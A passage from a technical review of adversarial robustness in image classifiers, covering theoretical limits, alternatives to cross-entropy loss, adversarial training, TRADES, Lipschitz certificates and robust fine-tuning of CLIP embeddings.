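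The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible image of a class. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be inaccurate even when the classes are well separated. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives the example of two concentric spheres separated by 0.3. A point on the outer sphere is typically 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere but 1.84 from a random point on its own sphere, so the nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels most outer points.

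To check whether ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier, Yang and colleagues trained a network on both the training and test images of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was 99.99%. This shows that the architecture is flexible enough to classify these particular images robustly, but not that a network can learn to be robust on images it hasn't seen.

They also measured how steep trained networks are near the test images. For each image, they searched the ε-ball for the largest ratio between the total change in the outputs and the largest change in any input value, and then averaged the ratios. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

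| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| Adversarial | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

Robust networks are much flatter, but flatness alone doesn't determine robustness. The gradient penalty gave nearly the same constant as adversarial training but less than half its accuracy under attack. These constants also depend on the scale of the outputs.

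The adversarially trained network was right on about 93% of the *training* images under attack, compared with 44% of the test images. It had therefore learned a function that was robust around most of the training images, but much of this robustness didn't carry over to new ones. With TRADES, adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 43 to 26 points and raised the test accuracy under attack to 52.32%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods. Their results are consistent with this, but a shortage of data could also explain them.

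### Classes that occupy tiny sets

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approach the question from the other side and ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate their condition. At least one class must be localised, meaning that most of its images lie in a set S with

volume of S ≤ C · exp(−an),

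where n is the number of values in an image, C is a constant and a depends on the perturbation budget. This may sound extreme, but a box that covers half the range of each value has a volume of 2⁻ⁿ, or about exp(−0.69n). The boxes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted to real classes were much smaller still.

Localisation is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, since two classes could occupy tiny sets that lie next to each other. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists under a stronger condition, which also requires the sets to be well separated. The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that real classes may meet a condition of this kind at small perturbation budgets, although a finite sample can't prove it.

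*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) aims to describe the vulnerability of a given classifier instead of proving that all classifiers are vulnerable. It assigns each input x an "escape energy" φ(x), the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that takes x to the decision boundary. The vulnerable share of inputs at budget δ is the probability that φ(x) ≤ δ. The 2018 theorems put a lower limit on this share for every classifier, under their assumptions. Huang treats whether a particular attack can find such a perturbation as a separate question, which is useful because a failed attack doesn't show that the vulnerable share is small. The theory includes no measurements of real images, so it doesn't establish how large the share has to be for photographs.

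### The cost in examples

Learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this for two Gaussian classes centred at θ and −θ, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A simple learner multiplies each example by its label (1 or −1), averages the results to get w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w · x.

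For example, suppose the inputs have 3,072 values, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3. With one training example, the score of a new input from the first class is about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 550, so mistakes are extremely rare. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, or about 3,900, which is enough to give most inputs the wrong label.

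Robustness takes several examples here, although one is enough for accuracy. With nine, averaging reduces the noise in each weight from 3 to 1, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 1,800. That leaves a score of roughly 1,300, more than five times its standard deviation.

The difference grows with the number of dimensions d. One example is still enough for accuracy if σ grows no faster than d^(1/4). The number of examples needed to average out the noise is proportional to σ², so it can grow as fast as √d, the rate that *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives for this model.

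Learning a robust classifier can take more examples than learning an accurate one, even when the classes are cleanly separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes separated by a gap just wide enough for the perturbation budget. Any straight line that separates the classes is accurate, but only one keeps the full distance from both. To find that line, a learner needs examples close to the edge of each class.

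### The cost in parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that fitting noisy labels smoothly also requires a large network. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, and its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the label noise by some amount m. Its Lipschitz constant L must then be at least of order

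√(nd/p),

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on m. The argument has three steps, with the images scaled to a typical length of 1:

1. If the data are spread out in all d dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. This property is called isoperimetry.
2. The label noise is random, so a fixed function can match it only by luck. The probability of matching it well enough on n examples is roughly exp(−m²nd/L²), ignoring constants.
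3. A network with p parameters can represent about eᵖ substantially different functions, ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about m²nd/L², which means that L is at least about m · √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If we set the other factors to 1, √(nd/p) is 12.4 for a million parameters, 3.9 for ten million and 1 for 154 million. A function needs a slope of at least 1.4 to give labels of 1 and −1 to two images that are √2 apart. By this rough estimate, a network with a million parameters would need a slope about nine times that.

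Even this wouldn't rule out robustness at the usual Euclidean budget. If CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 14, a constant of 12.4 on the scaled images corresponds to about 0.89 on the original ones. An output of 1 then can't fall to 0 unless the image moves by at least about 1.1.

The proven bound is also far weaker than the rough one. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) quotes it with its constants, including a factor of 1/512. Even with m = 1 and no logarithm, that factor reduces 12.4 to 0.024, well below the slope that any accurate classifier needs. The theorem also requires nm² to be at least 6,561 · log(8/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples, m must then be more than 0.52. In a task with labels of 1 and −1, at least 15% of the labels would have to be wrong.

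The law's argument is about fitting label noise. If every label follows from the image, a smooth rule may fit all the examples, and the law doesn't require L to be large. Most CIFAR-10 labels are clear, so the law probably constrains L very little there. It applies much better to Nakkiran's experiment, where a network became fragile while fitting the 10% of labels that were wrong.

The dimension in the formula is also too large for photographs. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions contain 90% of the variance, and using 98 as the dimension reduces nd to 4.9 million and √(nd/p) to about 2.2 for a million parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data that aren't spread out so evenly. But a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space describes the steepest slope anywhere, and a network could be steep near a few mislabelled images and flat near the rest.

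### Which limits apply to photographs?

None of these theorems rules out an accurate and robust classifier at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.50 in the Euclidean norm. Yang and colleagues also cite studies that calculated a lower bound on any classifier's error under attack on standard datasets, and the bound was zero for typical budgets.

Larger perturbation budgets do impose firm limits. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a perturbation of 0.106, or about 27 brightness steps, can turn either one into the image halfway between them. Any classifier must give that image a single label, so none can be robust on both originals at that budget. In the Euclidean norm, the estimate by Fawzi and colleagues implies that about a quarter of images are vulnerable to perturbations of roughly 1.4, if their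 generator is a good model of photographs.

The strongest version of the fourth view, that geometry makes every accurate classifier fragile, therefore has little support at the usual perturbation sizes, so a different loss or training method might do better. The sample-size results are harder to dismiss, because even if a robust classifier exists, 50,000 labelled images may be too few to find it, whichever loss the network minimises.

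## Is cross-entropy itself at fault?

Critics of cross-entropy make three claims that are easy to confuse: it permits large displacements, it causes them, and another loss computed on the same clean images would prevent them. The first is true, since networks A and B from the section on the training loss have exactly the same cross-entropy, even though B's embedding jumps from cat to deer inside the ε-ball.

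The same example limits what any replacement for cross-entropy can guarantee. Any loss computed only from the training images' embeddings or logits has the same value for both networks, and so does a penalty on the slope at the cat photograph. Another loss could still help if gradient descent on it usually led to networks like A, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Different pictures with the same class scores

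*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) attributes a different failure to cross-entropy, in which two pictures that look completely different get the same class scores. This can happen because cross-entropy rewards a network for keeping enough information to name the label, but not for keeping the rest.

To demonstrate this, they built an invertible network, which turns an image of d values into d numbers that can be converted back into the exact image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the logits, and the prediction depends only on them. The network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18, so making it invertible did little to reduce its accuracy.

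Running the network backwards makes it possible to combine two pictures:

x_mix = F⁻¹(logits of picture 1, remaining numbers of picture 2)

Here F is the network. The new image has exactly the same 1,000 logits as picture 1, but it looks like picture 2. Jacobsen and colleagues found they could combine almost any image content with any set of logits. They also used a gradient-based search to make images like this for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, but there the logits matched only approximately.

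Excessive invariance, where an obvious change to an image leaves the class scores the same, is the opposite of displacement, where an imperceptible change moves the embedding a long way. Both failures can occur in the same image. The altered photographs that Sabour and colleagues made look like the source image but are far from it in embedding space, and they are close to the guide image, which they look nothing like.

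A version of the two-spheres task shows that a network can have perfect training accuracy and still be excessively invariant. The inputs have 100 values and the spheres have radii of 1 and 10. Suppose a network uses only the first 50 values and sums their squares. The sum is typically about 0.5 on the inner sphere and 50 on the outer one, so the network is practically always right. But if we increase the 50 ignored values of a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer sphere, the output doesn't change. The network that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on this task had 100% accuracy and failed in a similar way.

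Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to guess the label from the numbers the prediction ignores:

minimise over the network, maximise over the second classifier: −log pₜ(logits) + log qₜ(remaining numbers)

Here pₜ and qₜ are the probabilities the two classifiers assign to the true label. The second classifier learns to make qₜ large, while the network learns to make qₜ small by moving all information about the label into the logits. In practice, the training objective also includes a term that encourages the remaining numbers to follow a simple distribution. After this training, replacing the remaining numbers on MNIST changed a digit's style but no longer changed which digit it was.

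They also tested the loss on digits with an easy clue added. In one version, the position of a single extra pixel gives away the label, and in another, the background texture does. At test time they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. The table shows the resulting error rates:

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
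| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to 38 points, but that figure comes from comparing their network with the ResNet. For the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by about 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second.

The pixel test shows both failures, because a network that relies on one pixel is insensitive to the digit and far too sensitive to the pixel. But a squared loss would allow this too, because it would be close to zero for a network that read only the pixel. The main experiments with independence cross-entropy don't include attacks within a small perturbation budget, so they show that it reduces excessive invariance but not whether it reduces displacement.

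### Reversing the labels

Other researchers replaced cross-entropy in order to resist small perturbations. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed reverse cross-entropy. With C classes and true label t, the loss is

loss(x, t) = −(1/(C − 1)) · Σ log pₖ(x), with the sum over every class k other than t.

This trains the network to give the true class the lowest probability and to divide the rest equally among the other classes. To make a prediction, one reverses the sign of every logit, so that the true class gets the highest score.

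The aim is to make altered images easier to detect. Ordinary cross-entropy hardly cares how a cat photograph's remaining 1% of probability is divided, but reverse cross-entropy pushes the wrong classes towards equal shares. This confines the embeddings of normal images to a narrower part of the space. A detector then measures how closely training images with the predicted label surround a new embedding, by averaging

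exp(−‖h(xᵢ) − h(x)‖² / σ²)

over those training images, where σ sets the distance that counts as close. It rejects images with a low average.

Pang and colleagues tested the combination against an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. On CIFAR-10, the smallest successful changes had an average root-mean-square size of 3.89 brightness steps, up from 1.26 with ordinary cross-entropy. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

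They describe the altered images as visibly noisy and easy for a person to filter out. That is plausible for MNIST, where the figure was 31.59 steps. But the CIFAR-10 figure of 3.89 steps is less than half the usual budget of 8, a change that hardly anyone notices. The detector didn't help much on CIFAR-10 either, because 88% of the altered images scored at least as well as the median training image.

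*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that, with ordinary training, the detector missed Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR even when the attack was not designed to evade it. On MNIST, the detector worked until the attack was adapted to evade it. No one seems to have independently tested reverse cross-entropy against newer attacks adapted to it, so the evidence for its advantage comes mainly from the original experiments.

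### Pulling each class towards a fixed centre

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) criticized cross-entropy more directly in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't specify where an embedding should be. They argue that training therefore spreads the embeddings thinly over the space. Since robust learning needs many examples, they wanted to pack each class's embeddings closely together so that every image would have many neighbours.

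An older method, the centre loss, adds this term to cross-entropy:

½ · ‖h(x) − cₜ‖²

Here cₜ is a centre for class t that moves during training. On its own, the term would let all the embeddings and centres shrink to zero. Pang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the centres in advance. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss drops cross-entropy altogether and uses

½ · ‖h(x) − μₜ‖²,

where the centres μₖ all have the same length and point as far apart as possible. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre.

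These are their CIFAR-10 results against 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. For the fixed-centre loss, they adapted the attack to use that loss instead of cross-entropy.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-entropy with moving centres | 92.8% | 4.3% |
| Fixed centres in random directions | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| Fixed centres as far apart as possible | 92.7% | 24.8% |

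*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Encouraging Discriminative Features* (2018) reports that adding the centre loss to cross-entropy makes networks substantially more robust. In this test, however, the centre loss with moving centres added less than one percentage point.

The fixed centres seem to do much better, but their measured robustness depended a lot on the effort behind the attack. Under an attack that doesn't use gradients, accuracy fell from 57% to 41% and then to 37% as the attack used more samples to estimate the best direction. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that the accuracy was approaching the PGD result.

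*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later tested the fixed-centre loss independently, as a representative of defences that replace cross-entropy. A better-adapted attack reduced the defence's accuracy to under 0.5% at practically the same budget.

The standard attack had failed partly because the class scores were so far apart. The highest was near 0 and the others near −200, so the cross-entropy was about 10⁻⁸⁶. A computer normally rounds both that value and its gradient to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to move in. The independent test also tried every wrong class for each image, which probably explains part of the difference from the original adaptive attack.

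Neural collapse should have made the failure less surprising, because long training with ordinary cross-entropy already produces the arrangement that the fixed centres impose. Every attack on the collapsed networks of Su and colleagues still succeeded, so cross-entropy's failure to gather the training embeddings can't be the main reason for fragility. Packing the embeddings together also doesn't give the network any new images to learn from.

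### Less separation in the hidden layers

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, came to almost the opposite recommendation. Their loss measures how well an embedding separates the classes. For a batch of b images it is

−(1/b) · Σᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/T) ).

The upper sum covers the other images with the same label as image i, and the lower sum covers every image except i. The temperature T determines how much distant images count. Suppose a cat has just two neighbours, another cat and a deer, both at a squared distance of 1, with T = 1. The fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the deer moves to a squared distance of 4, the loss falls to about 0.05.

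Frosst and colleagues trained networks to keep cross-entropy low at the output while making the soft nearest neighbor loss high in the hidden layers, which mixes the classes together there. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy over 100 runs rose slightly, from 89.71% to 89.90%. They suggest that mixing encourages the hidden layers to represent features that several classes share.

They claim that this makes unusual inputs easier to recognise, because such inputs have fewer neighbours from the predicted class in the hidden layers, but they explicitly don't claim that it makes a network robust. Using deep k-nearest neighbours, they found that agreement among an input's neighbours was a better guide to whether the prediction was correct. Adversarial examples also transferred less well between these networks. However, their attacks aimed at the classifier's label, and an attacker could also try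 to imitate the neighbours of a normal image.

A comparison with adversarial training makes the case for separation look weaker still. On MNIST, Frosst and colleagues measured the same loss in an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one:

| Network | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
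| Adversarially trained | 2.21 | 1.97 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The more robust network mixed the classes more in its convolutional layers and less in the fully connected one. The figures come from a single batch of 128 digits with T fixed at 100, so stretching an embedding would change the loss. They are suggestive evidence against the idea that robustness requires separating the classes at every layer.

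### Training one layer at a time

In most networks, one loss at the output trains every layer at once. Backpropagation carries the error signal back from the output, so nothing directly controls the arrangement of the embeddings in between. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train each layer separately instead. They finish one layer, freeze it and move on to the next, using the loss

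| d_between / d_within − α | + β · cross-entropy.

Here d_between is the average squared distance between embeddings of images from different classes, and d_within is the average for images from the same class. The target α is slightly above 1. A temporary classifier with fixed random weights supplies the cross-entropy at each hidden layer.

At a target of 1.1, two images of different classes are typically only about 5% farther apart than two images of the same class. This is much less separation than in neural collapse, where d_within approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. Ren and colleagues describe their aim as compact, well-separated classes, but a target this low also keeps the classes from becoming too compact.

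Ren and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. The networks were about as accurate as ones trained with backpropagation and lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise. The deeper layers were the most robust. They connect this robustness with smoother embeddings, in which the variance falls off faster from the main directions to the minor ones.

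FGSM is a single-step attack, though, and multi-step attacks are usually much stronger. The hidden units also use tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs, so small gradients could have weakened the attack. An adaptive multi-step attack would be a much more informative test. Even a strong result would show that controlling the hidden layers helps, rather than that cross-entropy does harm, because the method keeps cross-entropy as part of its loss.

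### Encoders trained without class labels

If class labels were the problem, networks trained without them should be less fragile. CLIP is a useful test because it learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. Its training brings each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. For picture i, the loss is

−log( exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / T) ),

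where v and u are picture and caption embeddings of length 1. A second term does the same for each caption. This is still cross-entropy, with the captions in the batch taking the place of the classes, so CLIP removes the fixed list of labels but not the form of the loss.

CLIP is also highly vulnerable to small perturbations, according to *ATAC* (2025), which fits the wide confident regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured. One response is to fine-tune CLIP on perturbed images, but then it is no longer trained only on clean examples.

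However, a wrong label from CLIP doesn't prove that the embedding moved far. Suppose a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with the caption "a photo of a cat" and 0.25 with "a photo of a deer". At the usual temperature of 0.01, the logits are 30 and 25, so CLIP gives "cat" a probability of about 99.3%. If the two captions have a similarity of 0.8, their embeddings are about 0.63 apart, and the picture's embedding needs to move only 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08, to reach the decision boundary. Two clean pictures with a similarity of 0.5 are 1 apart, so the displacement could be as small as 8% of the distance between them.

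Attacks on the embedding itself are better evidence, because they don't depend on how the embedding is later used. DINOv2 is trained on pictures alone to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) tests DINOv2 with attacks that reduce the similarity between the original and altered embeddings while changing the pixels as little as possible, and calls it "extremely vulnerable". *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that attacking a model's embeddings and its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a picture, damages performance on many tasks.

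*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that several methods of learning without labels cope better with ordinary image corruption. But it also cites a finding that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, was no safer against adversarial examples than a network trained with labels. DINO's loss is also a form of cross-entropy, between the outputs of two copies of the network, so this comparison is better evidence about labels than about the loss.

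*Beyond False Stability* (2026) adds random noise to clean pictures and to pictures altered to attack CLIP, then measures how far their embeddings drift. With weak noise, the embeddings of altered pictures drift slightly less than those of clean ones, but with strong noise they drift much more. An altered picture's embedding can therefore be quite stable under weak noise, even though a tiny, well-chosen change put it there.

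The difference under strong noise could help detect attacks, but a similar idea failed on CIFAR-10. One detector compared each image's logits with and without noise, and in its original evaluation it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that an adapted attack, based on copying another image's logits, fooled the classifier every time and was never detected.

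### How much is specific to cross-entropy

Cross-entropy can itself do harm, because the loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others, even after the model labels every training image correctly. In the clearest case, a two-spheres run by Gilmer and colleagues, further training with cross-entropy introduced errors into a model that had made none. Showing that cross-entropy specifically was responsible would require repeating the run with another loss. Nar and colleagues also concede that narrow margins aren't unique to cross-entropy.

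Large displacements can occur without cross-entropy. Sabour and colleagues found them in untrained networks with random weights. A network trained with the fixed-centre loss, which contains no cross-entropy, was almost as easy to fool as an ordinary one. The formula for the loss therefore seems to matter much less than which inputs the loss covers.

None of the replacements examined here has shown substantial robustness at 8/255 in an independent test with adapted attacks. Only one got such a test, and it lost nearly all of its claimed advantage. These results don't rule out a robust network trained with a loss on clean images. The gradient penalty that Yang and colleagues tested gave some accuracy under PGD, so information about the slope around an image seems to help even without perturbed copies. A clean-image loss might also lead gradient descent to a robust network for reasons nobody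 has identified.

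## What happens when training does hold neighbours together?

If embeddings move far because the ordinary training loss leaves out the points around each image, then a loss that includes those points should reduce the movement. Researchers have tested this explanation by training on perturbed images, by limiting how sharply a network's output can change with its input, and by keeping an image's embedding from moving much when the image is perturbed.

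### Training on the worst point nearby

Adversarial training changes where the loss is computed. Instead of the average loss at the training images, it minimises the average of the largest loss within the perturbation budget of each image:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(xᵢ + δᵢ, tᵢ)

Mądry and colleagues treat this as two nested problems. The inner one is to attack the current network, and the outer one is to find parameters that withstand the attack. For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

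1. Pick a random starting point in the ε-ball around each image.
2. Take several PGD steps, often ten, that raise the current network's loss.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss on them.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network from scratch.

Step 3 does not account for the worst point moving when θ changes. This is valid if PGD has found the true maximum, because small shifts of δ barely change the loss there, but in practice PGD only gets near it.

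If the cross-entropy stays below log 2 (about 0.69) everywhere in a ball around an input, the true class has a probability above one half throughout the ball, so no perturbation within it changes the predicted label. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, however low its loss.

The guarantee depends on how well PGD finds the worst perturbations. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, so the ball around an image contains many distinct points with similarly high loss. They conjecture that a network trained to resist PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

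This doesn't rule out isolated pockets. PGD would miss the bump in network B, from the section on the training loss, during both training and testing. Adversarial training works on real networks because their adversarial examples are much easier to find than that bump.

Adversarial training does make classifiers more robust. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and over 89% on MNIST against their strongest attacks. They still used cross-entropy loss, but computed it on adversarially perturbed inputs instead of the original ones. Their networks needed to be much larger than ones that classify only clean images, which suggests that a robust decision boundary is more complicated. Su and colleagues and Ismalej and colleagues both found that embeddings also move less after adversarial training.

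### Penalising the change itself

TRADES makes the stability of the output a separate part of the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two groups:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. TRADES uses one term for each kind of error:

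loss(x, t) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and β sets the weight of the second term. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the penalty in this form. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

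Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and a 10% probability of being a deer. If a perturbation changes these to 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.31. If it changes them to 10% and 90%, the penalty is 1.76.

The second term penalises differences between the outputs at x and x + δ. It doesn't contain the true label, so one can also compute it on unlabelled pictures. When δ is zero, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the attack from a tiny random δ.

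They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it using 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points and raised accuracy under attack by 24. Most of the gain came at the lower weights. Going from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised accuracy under attack by only one.

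Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs on a line, where the label alternates between neighbouring intervals of width ε. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly has no robustness in this example, because every input is within ε of the other class. Yang and colleagues found that classes of photographs are much farther apart, so photographs don't seem to be arranged like this at the usual perturbation budgets. The drop in clean accuracy in the table probably has more to do with what this network could learn from 50,000 images.

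### Limits built into the network

Another approach limits the steepness of the network directly, without searching for bad points. Spectral regularisation penalises the largest singular value of each layer's weights, the most that the layer can stretch a change. A stricter method divides each layer's weights by that value, so that no layer can lengthen a change. The product of the layers' maximum stretch factors, which came to about 793,000 for AlexNet, is then at most 1. This makes the network 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its logits never move farther than its input.

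A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the predicted label of a given input. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the guaranteed Euclidean radius depends only on the gap between the top two logits, and the formula from the first section gives it as gap/√2. A gap of 0.8 gives a radius of 0.57, which is larger than the usual perturbation budget of 0.50. The gap would have to exceed 2.46 to cover every perturbation that changes each input value by at most 8/255.

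The constraint is not enough by itself, because any network can meet it by scaling down its logits, as the first section showed. Training must also produce wide gaps between the true class's logit and the others under the constraint. The Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues encourages this by adding √2 · L · ε to the logit of every wrong class before computing the loss. The true class then has the largest logit only if the certificate covers all perturbations up to size ε.

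A bound for the whole network can be far too pessimistic about one input. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, improve it by leaving out neurons that stay switched off near that input. For example, take a network with two input values, three hidden neurons and two scores:

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, 3x₂ − 6)

cat score = h₁ and deer score = h₂ + h₃

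At the input (3, 1), the cat score is 3 and the deer score is 1, so the gap is 2. One can work out the certificate as follows:

1. The largest singular values of the two layers are √10 and √2, so L is at most about 4.47. The guaranteed radius is 2/(√2 × 4.47), or about 0.32.
2. The third neuron computes 3 × 1 − 6 = −3 before the negative result becomes zero. This number changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, so the neuron stays off for any perturbation shorter than 1.
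3. Without that neuron, both layers have a largest singular value of 1. Inside the ball of radius 1, L is therefore 1, and the formula gives 2/√2, or about 1.41.
4. The bound L = 1 holds only inside the ball, so the certificate is the smaller number, 1.

The label changes at a distance of about 1.21, so the certificate of 1 is correct, and it is three times as large as the first one. A claim of 1.41 would have been wrong, because the third neuron switches on before that distance and raises the deer score.

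Muthukumar and Sulam report that their local constants were typically two to three times smaller than the global ones. This improvement is small compared with the roughly 40-fold slack that Tsuzuku and colleagues found in another small network.

A certificate covers every point in the ball, including any that attacks would miss. At first, training for provable robustness greatly reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list a 2018 network trained this way that classified only 27.07% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when clean and 23.54% under PGD attack. In the same comparison, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% and 47.04%, but its robustness was not proven.

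### Holding CLIP's embeddings in place

All these methods act on the class scores. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, act on the embedding itself, which makes theirs the most direct test of whether holding neighbours together is enough. They start from CLIP's finished image encoder and fine-tune a copy of it, with embedding h, by solving

minimise over θ: Σ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖h(x + δ) − h_orig(x)‖²

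Here h_orig(x) is the embedding that the original CLIP gives to the clean image. The model is trained to give the perturbed image this same embedding, and the clean image too, because δ can be zero. The method, called FARE, uses no labels, captions or cross-entropy. It needed two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

If the embedding barely moves, the label can't change. In the CLIP example from the previous section, the embedding had to move by at least about 8% of its length for the label to change.

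Schlarmann and colleagues compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP by ordinary adversarial training with the ImageNet class names as labels. The table shows average accuracy on 13 other datasets, which neither method used for fine-tuning:

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
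| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE, which trains without labels, raised accuracy under attack from zero to between 20% and 46% on kinds of images that were mostly absent from its training data. It was about as robust as TeCoA in most comparisons and kept about seven points more accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, TeCoA did better on both clean and attacked images, so training with labels helps with the labelled classes but distorts the embedding for other classes.

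These results support the first view. The targets were the embeddings from CLIP's ordinary training, so CLIP's arrangement of clean pictures was compatible with a good deal of robustness. The ordinary training had lacked a condition on the points around each picture. The tests used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, though, so the true robust accuracies may be somewhat lower.

The encoder also couldn't reproduce the old embeddings exactly. For the version trained at 4/255, average clean accuracy fell by 12 points, but the drop varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT's satellite photographs, but only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10's everyday objects. On the third view, CLIP may recognise satellite photographs by faint patterns that a robust encoder has to ignore. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning on ImageNet, which consists mostly of ordinary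 photographs, may have damaged the embeddings of other kinds of picture. Repeating the fine-tuning with satellite photographs included would help to distinguish the two explanations.

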